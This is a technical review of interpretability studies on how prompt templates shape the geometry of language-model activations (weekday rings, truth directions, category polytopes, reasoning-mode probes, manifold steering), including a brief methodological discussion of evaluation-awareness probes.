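David and Fomin suggest that the stated rule and the later readout account for the difference, but their own results indicate that the rule may not be needed to explain it. Like Park and colleagues, they found the usual order at the day token and found that Llama 3.1 8B did not adopt the imposed order. Either finding would lead one to expect what Park and colleagues saw. Giving Gemma 31B the example pairs and recording both positions would show whether rules and examples have different effects.

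### A large shift and a small change of shape

David and Fomin compared 36 types of query using a tree of everyday nouns, not weekdays, and found that changing the query mostly shifted the whole arrangement of points. The type of query accounted for 97% of the variance in the points' positions. Once they moved the arrangements to a common centre, the shape for each query had a correlation of 0.70 with the average shape. A noun's position varied between queries by about three quarters of the distance between a parent and a child in the tree. The template effect was therefore very large, but the template-value interaction was also large enough to blur the shape.

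A complete change of shape can account for only a small share of the variance. Suppose four stories combine two topics with two emotions, with topic t and emotion e each coded as 0 or 1. A question about topic produces the activation (4t, e, 0), and a question about emotion produces (t, 4e, 20). Under the first question, stories on the same topic are 1 apart and stories with the same emotion are 4 apart. Under the second, these distances are reversed. Adding one fixed vector, (−1.5, 1.5, 20), to every activation accounts for 98.9% of the squared change between the questions, but the whole reversal is in the remaining 1.1%.

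Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured this with real prompts. They gave three language models the same texts under different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" One set had 1,920 short stories, and another had 1,247 texts containing numbers. They also tested three models that process images. At the last token of the prompt, they looked for a single map that would turn the activations under one question into those under the other, and tried five kinds of map in order of flexibility:

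1. a shift of every point by the same vector;
2. a shift with a rotation or reflection and uniform scaling;
3. the same, but with a different scale for each axis;
4. an affine map, which can also mix the dimensions;
5. a nonlinear map.

On held-out texts and images, the shift explained the largest share of the change. But a shift preserves every distance between points, and rotation with uniform scaling preserves the ranking of those distances, so neither can alter a rank-based RSA result. The affine map was the simplest map to come close to the geometry under the second question, and the nonlinear map added comparatively little. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted the mapped activations into a running model, a shift alone moved the answers towards the second question, and the more flexible maps moved them further.

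*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* measured how about 1,000 concept words move in 23 models when the context changes from a neutral sentence to one about, for example, a typical situation or the feelings that the word evokes. It found no dominant direction of movement, as the main direction of variation explained only 7–15% of the variance. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones. The pattern of movements in one model also predicted movements in others better than chance.

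The low percentage is compatible with a large common shift, because PCA subtracts the average movement before computing directions. The same study reports deviations from the average direction that correspond to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees, so roughly 40–60% of a movement's squared length still lies along the common direction. In a templated experiment, a new sentence will therefore move all the words partly together and partly each in its own way.

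Repeated wording can also acquire a geometry of its own. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, followed activations from token to token through a prompt. If vₖ is the step from one token's activation to the next, the bend at that point is the angle

cₖ = arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖)),

and a path is straighter when its average bend is smaller. This is a different object from a concept manifold, because its points are successive tokens rather than values of one concept.

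In Gemma 2 27B, the path became straighter as the model read more of a random walk through a grid of 36 words. Across five context lengths, the average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to permitted next words. In prompts made of worked examples, such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga", adding examples straightened the path over the fixed line break and "A:" but not over the answers. Hosseini and colleagues did not alter the activations, so the link with prediction is only a correlation. The fixed part of a template can change steadily while the part that carries the value does not, so a change along a whole prompt is weak evidence of a change in the concept.

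### Stored or assembled

These experiments bear on a dispute about what a template reveals. One view is that a model learns the geometry of a concept in training and stores it, and the prompt selects the relevant parts. The other is that the model assembles the geometry from the prompt each time.

Evidence for storage comes from ordinary text, where Engels and colleagues found circles of weekdays without using a template. The circle of dates also recurs across model families. It appears even when the question is who came first, although a line from January to December would be enough to answer that for most sets of three dates. The usual order of the days also remains at the tokens for the days themselves after a rule cancels it. Selection would also explain the results of Cheng and Kriegeskorte. If one linear map nearly converts the geometry for one question into the geometry for another,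 even for new texts, the information for the second question was already present under the first. The prompt would only have to enlarge some dimensions and shrink others.

The argument that models build these shapes from the prompt rests on words forming shapes that the model can't have stored for them. No training text puts "apple", "river" and "chair" on a ring, yet such words form rings and levels when a prompt describes those shapes. David and Fomin found that a set of unrelated nouns closed into a ring when the prompt included a statement that the last item leads back to the first, and stayed open without it. Stored facts about weekdays also can't explain why the same seven days form a scrambled ring under one prompt and three levels under another.

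| Result | Stored and selected | Assembled from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| weekday circle in ordinary text | explains it | explains it only if the text supplies the order |
| usual order at the day token after a contrary rule | explains it | needs assembly to happen at later tokens |
| scrambled order at the end of the sentence | needs the stored ring to be rearranged | explains it |
| rings and levels of unrelated nouns | needs a general pattern that any words can fill | explains it |
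| one linear map between two questions | explains it | allows it but does not predict it |
| usual order retained in Qwen 9B | explains it | needs the model to fail at assembly |

The fourth row doesn't rule out the storage view. A model may have stored general shapes for lists, cycles and hierarchies, and the prompt may only assign words to places in them. David and Fomin leave a similar question open for weekdays, because their measurements can't show whether the model builds a new ring or reconfigures the old one.

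The geometry that forms as a model reads a prompt may also be less useful to the model than it looks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) used Park and colleagues' word-grid task and found that models often could not use the resulting representations flexibly. A clear shape at the end of a prompt may therefore be a by-product of reading the prompt.

The evidence best supports the view that the geometry at the value's own token is mostly what the model learned in training. It also suggests that the geometry at later tokens increasingly reflects the prompt's statements and questions, at least in models that can follow the prompt. Of the six shapes that Bhalla and colleagues reported, the helix of years and the circle of weekdays are the most likely to reflect structure learned in training, because only those two come from the value's own token.

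This is an extrapolation, because the experiments that separate the two views use prompts that contradict what the model knows, and "They are {age} years old." contradicts nothing. One could test it with a milder conflict by putting "Animals of this species die of old age at 20" before the age sentence and varying the age from 1 to 20. If the activations at the full stop for an animal of 18 moved towards those for a person of 80, the model would be combining the number with the context. If they stayed close to those for a person of 18, the template would be revealing a scale of human ages that the model applies regardless of context.

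## Categories that are tied to their own wording

Researchers can usually put every number into the same sentence, so the surrounding words don't indicate which number fills the blank. Categories often need different sentences. A researcher who compares abstract and concrete concepts might write "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" for one group and "One of the components of limestone is" for the other, because neither sentence suits both. Other categories come from separate datasets, with different formats and lengths. If the activations for two such categories form separate clusters, the model may be representing a difference between the categories or only between the sentences.

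### Two classes and two templates

The table gives the average activation for each combination of class and sentence. Here a is the average for abstract words in the debate sentence, c is the change from switching to concrete words, t is the change from switching sentences, and i is any interaction between the two.

| | Debate sentence | Components sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract words | a | a + t |
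| Concrete words | a + c | a + c + t + i |

A study that gives each class its own sentence fills only the top left and bottom right cells. These cells differ by c + t + i, and nothing in the data shows how much of that is c. A linear probe could separate the classes perfectly even if c and i were both zero. More prompts don't help, because they all fall into the same two cells.

With all four cells, the difference within a column is the effect of the class for a fixed sentence, which is c for the debate sentence and c + i for the components sentence. However, using all four cells produces some odd text, such as "A nuance of the debate over limestone is".

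### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, looked for separate representations of three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They took 250 problems of each kind, using a different benchmark for each.

| Kind of reasoning | Benchmark | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| deductive (applying rules) | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 | 73.2% |
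| inductive (generalising from cases) | ARC-Challenge | 4 | 93.6% |
| abductive (finding the best explanation) | αNLI | 2 | 91.2% |

At the last token of the prompt in layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The activations formed three well-separated groups with different estimated dimensions, from about 21 for deduction to 34 for abduction. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily reached 100% too, because each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark. Researchers often cite results like these as evidence of distinct internal representations, but here the separation could reflect differences between the benchmarks instead.

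Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format from the activations. They used regression to predict each activation from its source, the number of answer options, and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what remained was about 33.5% accurate, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format accounts for the entire separation.

Removing the source also removes the kind of reasoning. Suppose one coordinate is 1 and 3 for two deductive problems, and 11 and 13 for two inductive ones. Regression on the source predicts the average of each class, 2 and 12, which leaves residuals of −1 and 1 in both. This removes the gap between the classes, whether it came from the format or from the reasoning.

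The same happens with any activations. Ordinary regression on class indicators leaves remainders that average zero within every class. When all the classes have the same average, the best logistic probe gives every coordinate a weight of zero, so it does no better than guessing. Sahoo and colleagues used a logistic probe, but their regression was ridge regression, which shrinks the predictions a little, and they scored the probe on held-out problems. Their result could therefore differ slightly from chance, but it would have been close to chance even if Qwen had a perfect representation of deduction.

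They acknowledge in their limitations that the method may remove real signal, and they suggest removing only the option count and response length. That would be more informative, but response length is a property of the answer the model goes on to write, so it may result from how the model reasons.

In the one less circular comparison in their data, the probe still told the two four-option benchmarks apart almost perfectly, so the option count can't explain everything. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the remaining separation to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject matter, which is plausible but untested. They also report that a probe given only the option count was 33.3% accurate. This is chance, but they take it as a sign that the count is easy to exploit. Two options always mean αNLI, so a probe that used the count properly would be right about two thirds of the time.

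In one of two further tests of the model's behaviour, Sahoo and colleagues compared its written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time, which they call only marginally above chance. But with several hundred problems, the difference from chance is around five standard errors, so the written reasoning probably did vary somewhat between benchmarks.

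In the other test, steering, they added the difference between two class centroids to the activations while the model worked on problems it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same strength. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the centroid difference, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

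Random directions are a sensible control, because a large enough push in any direction can change an answer. But the test used at most 15 problems. If it used all 15, the real direction corrected six and the random ones corrected just under five on average. A test this small could easily miss a real effect, so it can't show that the direction has no role in reasoning.

The study shows that 100% probe accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning modes when each mode has its own benchmark. Its data don't establish the title's claim that the probe detected format instead of reasoning, because they include no cases where format and reasoning mode would predict different labels.

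### Filling all four cells

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, included the missing combinations of category and format for a different pair of categories, tests of a model and ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish the two and had interpreted the probes' accuracy as a sign that models know when someone is testing them. But the tests were usually multiple-choice or similarly structured questions, while the ordinary prompts were casual requests.

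Devbunova trained one probe in this standard way and another on all four combinations of class and format. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test, using the last token in layer 24 of the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts | Class | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions from three benchmarks | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
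| opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | test | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats | ordinary use | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels followed the format in every row. When another model rewrote the requests in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so formal language alone didn't have this effect. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the probe's two training sets.

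The probe trained on all four sets separated the classes even when format was no longer a reliable clue. Regression could not have found such a difference in the reasoning data. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the result as a genuine context signal.

That reading may be too generous, because the source of the prompts still matches the class even though the format no longer does. Both sets of ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT and neither set of tests does, so the probe could have learned what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. It also labelled none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. Those prompts read like user requests, but a probe for testing in general should arguably have caught some of them.

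Researchers can also give the classes a common source from the start. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) had one language model write every example from the same prompt, then used classifiers to label the examples. The study warns that subtle patterns in the text may still reveal the label.

### Abstract and concrete words in five frames

The debate and components sentences come from a study of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, by the independent researcher CharlesL. *Multiple Independent Semantic Axes in Gemma 3 270M* used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active for each class, and measured the overlap as

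J = features active for both classes / features active for either class.

The overlap in activated features was 0.102 between abstract and concrete prompts, compared with 0.28–0.29 between positive and negative prompts and between animate and inanimate prompts. A low value means the two classes activate mostly different features.

To find out how much of this came from the sentences, CharlesL put ten abstract and ten concrete words into five frames. One was the original pair of sentences. The other four used the same wording for both classes: "Limestone is", "Describe limestone:", "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone". CharlesL also ran tests with no frame and with about 280 sentences from Wikipedia.

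| Text around the word | Overlap between the classes |
|---|---|
| original sentences, different for each class | 0.059 |
| four shared frames | about 0.17–0.24 |
| no other words | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

The classes were still separated in the shared frames, but they overlapped roughly three times as much as with the original sentences. The class-specific wording had therefore exaggerated the difference but did not account for all of it. CharlesL draws the same conclusion.

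Features for concrete words were also more consistent across frames than features for abstract words. CharlesL counted a feature as robust if it favoured the same class in at least four of the five frames. Concrete words had 57 robust features, 33 of which favoured them in all five frames. Abstract words had 18, only four of which did so. One possible reason is that limestone has much the same properties in any sentence, while the relevant side of immigration policy depends on what the sentence is about.

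The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret. Its overlap of 0.325 is higher than the values that marked the weaker distinctions in the original study, but the comparison isn't exact, because varied sentences activate more features and CharlesL recorded the Wikipedia activations at the word itself rather than at the last token. All 75 robust features were active somewhere in the Wikipedia sentences, but CharlesL didn't check whether they still favoured the same class.

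Changing the frame also can't correct for the choice of words. About 30% of the robust features seemed to respond to accidental properties of the list, such as the letter "m", which several of the concrete words contain. The abstract words included governance, censorship and inequality, while the concrete ones included limestone, granite and volcano. A model that distinguished politics from geology would produce much the same separation in all five frames. Repeating the test with random divisions of the 20 words would show how much overlap to expect by chance. Adding abstract terms from geology or concrete objects from politics would separate the effect of topic from the effect of whether a word is abstract or concrete.

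### A request to judge truth

True and false statements can share a template. Replacing "France" with another country makes "The city of Paris is in France" false, so the wording needn't reveal whether a statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used statements like this to train linear probes on the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A probe's weights define a "truth direction", along which true statements score higher than false ones.

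Even with a shared template, a probe can learn something narrower than truth. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4–10 classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly but mislabeled nearly all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." This would be expected if the probes detected whether the city and country match, since a match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, the probes began to work for both kinds of statement.

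Poulis and colleagues also tested whether asking about truth changes the direction. They put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, then compared the new direction with the one for the bare statement. As controls, they replaced the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence.", which kept the number of tokens the same.

| Before the statement | After it | Direction compared with the bare statement |
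|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | very different in early and middle layers, and close to a right angle for simple facts |
| Is the following correct? | Answer. | almost the same change as with the colon |
| Is the following correct? | nothing | very similar |
| Green table running bright. | Answer: | different in most layers, but less so than with the question |
| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | different in most layers, but less so than with the question |

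Extra words that have nothing to do with truth therefore turned the direction too. The question had a larger effect, but only when "Answer:" followed the statement. This suggests that the ending causes much of the effect, perhaps because it makes the model prepare a reply at the token where the researchers measure the direction. The table doesn't include a prompt with "Answer:" and no prefix, which would show the effect of the ending alone.

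Different requests to judge truth gave closely matching directions, so noise in fitting the probes is unlikely to explain why these directions differ so much from the one for the bare statement.

A second measure showed a clearer difference between the request to judge truth and the control prefixes. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on one task and tested them on others, scoring them by the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one. In layer 25, a probe trained on bare sums like "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on statements about cities. With the request added, it scored 1.0, and a probe trained on two-step sums improved from weak transfer to 0.96. With the control prefixes, transfer was about the same as for bare statements. The request itself, rather than the extra words, seems to bring the representations of different kinds of truth closer together.

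### The same relation as multiple choice

A format can also affect some parts of a model more than others. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) studied relations such as "is the opposite of" in Llama 3.1. Their prompts gave several examples of a relation and asked for another, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, or multiple choice. Opposites and categories appeared in all three formats.

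They looked at attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, and added up the outputs of two selected groups:

- **Function vectors** combine the heads that have the most effect on the model's answer, according to activation patching.
- **Concept vectors** combine the three heads whose outputs best group the prompts by relation, according to RSA.

Function vectors for open questions clustered by relation, even across languages. Those for multiple-choice questions clustered by format, so prompts about opposites and prompts about categories had similar vectors. Concept vectors were more stable. For the same relation, their average similarity was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

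The follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), extended this to seven relations and four models. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from different formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90 regardless of relation. The figure for concept vectors was 0.55, so they still carry some information about the format.

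The grouping by relation arises partly because the researchers chose the heads for that property. Steering gives more independent evidence, since it used different prompts. When the model had to continue from "salty", a function vector for opposites taken from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 percentage points. A concept vector from the same prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. But when the formats matched, the function vector was slightly stronger, raising the probability of "sweet" by 56 points, compared with 49 for the concept vector.

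Most template studies record residual-stream activations, which contain the outputs of both groups of heads and much else. Whether these activations cluster by relation or by format therefore depends on which contributions are larger at that token and layer. For some relations, there may be no part of the activation that stays the same across formats. The 2025 study also tested "previous" and "next", though only with open questions, and no head grouped those prompts well across tasks. The best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations between words, such as opposites.

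### Categories without a template

One way to avoid the influence of a sentence is to study vectors that don't depend on one. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, using the vectors with which the original Gemma 2B chooses its next token. They are a different group from the one that tested weekdays in a new order. Each token y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y), and the model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the final activation.

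They first transformed these vectors so that they have the same spread in every direction, a step called whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ).

Then they gave each category a vector ℓ, chosen so that words in the category have about the same dot product with it and other words have a dot product near zero. They defined the representation of a set of categories as the polytope with these vectors as its corners. Mammals, birds and fish form a triangle, and adding a fourth category makes a tetrahedron. Shapes like these, which have the fewest corners possible for their dimension, are called simplices.

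The theory also makes a prediction about hierarchies. Making an animal word more likely shouldn't favour mammals over birds, so what distinguishes mammals from other animals should be at right angles to what makes something an animal:

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

Park and colleagues found this pattern in hundreds of categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

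Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on meaningless categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". These categories also formed simplices and showed the same kind of right angles. Animal categories did too when the researchers replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones.

The simplices need little explanation. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in a plane form a tetrahedron. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, three category vectors will almost never fall on a line by chance, and four will almost never fall in a plane.

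The right angles follow from whitening and from the way the word lists overlap. Whitening pushes the word vectors towards right angles with each other, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Suppose the four nonsense words are exactly at right angles and have length one. A category vector is then the average of its words:

- all four words: (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
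- "toaster" and "penguin" only: (½, ½, 0, 0)

The dot product of these two vectors is ¼, and so is the dot product of the first with itself. The difference between them is therefore perpendicular to the first. The calculation doesn't use any facts about toasters or penguins, so it works for any list and any part of that list.

One of the polytope paper's authors agreed, in a comment on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The revised paper added several. In the most important one, Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so the smaller list was no longer fully contained in the larger one. They also shuffled the vectors among the words, which keeps the lists but destroys their meaning.

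With separate samples, the right angles remained for the real categories but not for the shuffled ones, where the cosine was around −0.2. This is close to the simplified case, where the cosine should be about −0.24 if a subcategory has half the words of its parent and each sample includes 70% of the words. The cosine doesn't drop this way for real mammals because they resemble other animals, including ones that aren't in the sample. The revised paper also shows that held-out words project onto their category's vector about as strongly as predicted, but not when the categories are shuffled.

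The random-concept test therefore undermines the claim that a simplex, or a right angle between nested categories, is by itself evidence that a model has organised those categories, but not the narrower claim that real categories have shared directions that extend to new words. The size of a simplex may be more informative than its shape. A reader who repeated the test with random words from Gemma's vocabulary again found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

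Neither paper shows that a template would reveal a polytope inside the model. Park and colleagues analysed output vectors and say their whitening method works only for the final layer.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the hierarchy that remains. It predicts from word statistics that the leading principal components will separate broad categories and later ones their subdivisions, and it finds this pattern in both word embeddings and language models. In this account, the right angles need only be approximate. Karkada and colleagues had explained arches and circles by the tendency of words that occur in similar contexts to end up with similar vectors, and the paper extends that explanation to categories.

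## Does the model use the shape that the template reveals?

Later layers can draw on everything in an activation, but they may use only part of it. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* illustrates this with a helix:

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t).

The first coordinate alone gives t exactly. If the next layer needs only t, removing the other two need not affect the output, although it would change the plot from a helix to a straight line.

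Templates quite likely reveal some shapes that the model doesn't use. Karkada and colleagues derived circles and arches from the statistics of text, without assuming that a model computes anything with them. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but fails at weekday arithmetic.

To find out whether a shape matters, researchers change the activation while the model runs, by steering or by activation patching. They can also limit a patch to a few directions:

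new activation = x + PPᵀ(x′ − x).

Here x is the activation in the current run, x′ is the activation from another run, and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors. The patch changes x only along these vectors. If patching a single direction changes the answer as much as replacing the whole activation, that direction is enough to control the answer. The model may also store the same information elsewhere, so the test doesn't show that the direction is necessary.

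Steering along a curve is harder than steering along a line. On the helix, raising t by 1 means adding (1, cos(t + 1) − cos t, sin(t + 1) − sin t), which depends on t, so a fixed steering vector works only where the shape is nearly straight.

### From "freezing" to "hot"

Bhalla and colleagues tested five of their six template shapes by steering Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure was:

1. Run PCA on the layer 19 activations from one template, and keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance.
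2. Divide the range of values into 5–10 bins of equal width, and average the activations in each bin.
3. Place 5–10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair of neighbouring averages.
4. Choose one base prompt with a value near the middle of the range.
5. For each point, subtract the overall mean and add the difference to the base prompt's activation in layer 19.
6. Record the probabilities of a few chosen next words.

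For temperature, the base prompt might be "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is", and the words were "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning". For age, the sentence continued with "They are", and the words included "young" and "elderly". Bhalla and colleagues report that the probabilities of these words changed smoothly and predictably along each path. They conclude that the shapes influence the model's behaviour and are not just geometric artefacts.

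The test shows that differences between temperatures in layer 19 affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the shape, because it includes no path that leaves the curve. Temperature formed a line, so a straight path from the coldest average to the hottest would probably have produced the same words in the same order.

Taken literally, the fifth step also moves the path off the curve, because the base prompt's activation is already some distance from the mean. For example, if the base prompt for weekdays contains Wednesday, adding the vector for a day on the far side of the circle nearly cancels Wednesday's own vector and leaves the activation near the centre of the circle rather than at the other day. If the outputs were still orderly, the model can't have depended much on exact positions along the shape.

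The shape and the base prompt also come from the same template, so the test shows only that the temperature vectors work in a sentence about today's weather. They might not work in "The soup is 150 degrees Fahrenheit", and soup temperatures might not form the same line.

Engels and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can use a shape in prompts other than those that revealed it. They took a weekday plane from an autoencoder for Mistral 7B, rather than from their arithmetic prompts, and used it to change the model's representation of the starting day in questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Within the plane, they set the activation to the new day's position on the circle. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts.

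They scored the result by subtracting the new answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) from the original answer's logit, so a negative score means that the new answer is ahead. In layer 8, the average score was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with a circle fitted to the arithmetic prompts. When they applied both in layer 6 without refitting, the plane scored −2.32, but the circle scored 0.03, leaving the two answers about level. The circle was therefore slightly better in its own layer but much less robust to a change of layer.

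### Along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, added the comparison that the temperature test lacks. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from one value to another both along a curve and in a straight line, using four kinds of prompt:

- **Weekdays:** "What day is {k} days after {day}?"
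- **Months:** "What month is {k} months after {month}?"
- **Letters:** "Starting at letter {letter}, we increment by {k}. The result is letter"
- **Ages:** "Alice is {age} years old. Bob is {k} years older than Alice", followed by a question about Bob's age

They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 and averaged over prompts with the same answer, so the resulting shape is a curve of answers rather than of the values in the blank. For example, "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the centroid for Wednesday.

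They fitted one smooth curve through these centroids and another through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. If the first curve matters for behaviour, distances along it should match distances along the second. Steering along it should also produce probabilities close to those the model gives without any steering. To measure how far two sets of probabilities p and q differ, they used

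D = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when the two are identical. At each of 50 points along a path, they took the distance from the steered output to the nearest point on the output curve, and they added up the results.

| Answer | Prompts | Match with output distances: along the curve | Match: straight line | Departure from normal outputs: along the curve | Departure: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
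| weekday | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| month | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| letter | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| age | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along a straight line moved the model's outputs 2.8 times as far from normal as steering along the curve. Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve made Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday the most likely answers in turn. The straight path skipped days, and on some straight paths unrelated words became more likely than any of the possible answers.

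Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For weekdays, months and letters, the activation curve accounted for 75–78% of the variance in the paths they found, compared with 23–42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%.

The two kinds of steering followed different routes, and curved steering replaced only the first 64 principal components of the activation, while straight steering replaced all of it. This second difference probably doesn't explain the results for weekdays and letters. The activations for the 49 weekday prompts can vary in at most 48 directions, and those for the 48 letter prompts in at most 47, so 64 components cover all the variation within each set. The curve's advantage was about as large for weekdays and letters as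 for months and ages.

A more important qualification is that the curve passes exactly through the centroids of the intermediate days, where one would expect normal outputs. A path of straight segments from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday would also pass through them. The experiment shows that going through the intermediate days works better than skipping them, but not that the stretch of curve between two neighbouring days represents anything.

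### Seven spokes

*Spokes, not a Ring* examines that stretch. Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve through seven weekday centroids, but used 20 neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Each sentence appeared with all seven days, for 140 prompts. They avoided arithmetic questions in the main experiment because a prompt that forces the model to name a day might itself make the representation look discrete.

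They steered at the day's token in layer 2 by adding

σ(u) − c,

where σ(u) is a point on the ring and c is the centroid of the day in the sentence. They then recorded the output probabilities and the layer 28 activation at the full stop. Equal steps round the ring had very unequal effects. Near a day, little changed, while between two days both measures changed rapidly.

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change in the layer 2 activation alters the activation in layer 28. Earlier work suggests that activations from normal use tend to lie where sensitivity is low. On the weekday ring, sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day. The low regions extended outwards beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between days than at the days themselves.

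| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the pattern is strong along the ring but modest over all directions. It is barely present in GPT-2 XL. The pattern may arise simply because English has seven day names and the model's output has a token for each. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output, the pattern weakened but didn't disappear.

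They then looked for anything that the model might represent between two days. The obvious candidate, the time of day, shifted a day's position on the ring by only a few degrees. To test whether this small shift affects the model's predictions, they calculated the hour it predicted for sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along a direction off the ring that separates early from late times moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day at that token, but not by moving round the ring.

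Uncertainty between two days also did not move activations round the ring. Across 6,720 prompts, the wording ranged from "always" on one day and "never" on the other to the reverse. Activations were 21–27% closer to the centre when the prompt favoured neither day than when it was certain. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, where an intermediate position would be most natural, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

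The last test used 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. At first, the activations for each day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, so some seemed to lie between days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final word with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly moved all the days together, which is a template effect, rather than rotating them around the ring.

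They conclude that the model has seven discrete weekday states arranged in a circle, and that the arcs between them don't represent intermediate values. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations a model normally uses, and that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

### Why one study finds a smooth ring and the other finds steps

Wurgaft and colleagues found that behaviour changed smoothly along the weekday curve, while Gupta and colleagues found that it changed in steps. Both used Llama 3.1 8B, but most of their other experimental choices differed.

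| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | arithmetic question | sentence that mentions a day |
| What each centroid represents | the answer | the day in the sentence |
| Token steered | the last one before the answer | the day |
| Layer steered | 28 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

The prompt isn't the main cause of the difference, because Gupta and colleagues obtained both results with the arithmetic question. Steering at "Monday" in layer 2 produced steps, with sensitivity 3.56 times as high between days as at them, while steering at the last token in layer 28 produced a smooth change. The two experiments differed in both layer and token, and the effects of each are hard to separate because information about the day moves from "Monday" to the last token in the layers between.

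The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about how to interpret them. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a smooth change there passes almost directly into the output. As Gupta and colleagues argue, this would happen whether or not earlier layers represent anything between Monday and Tuesday.

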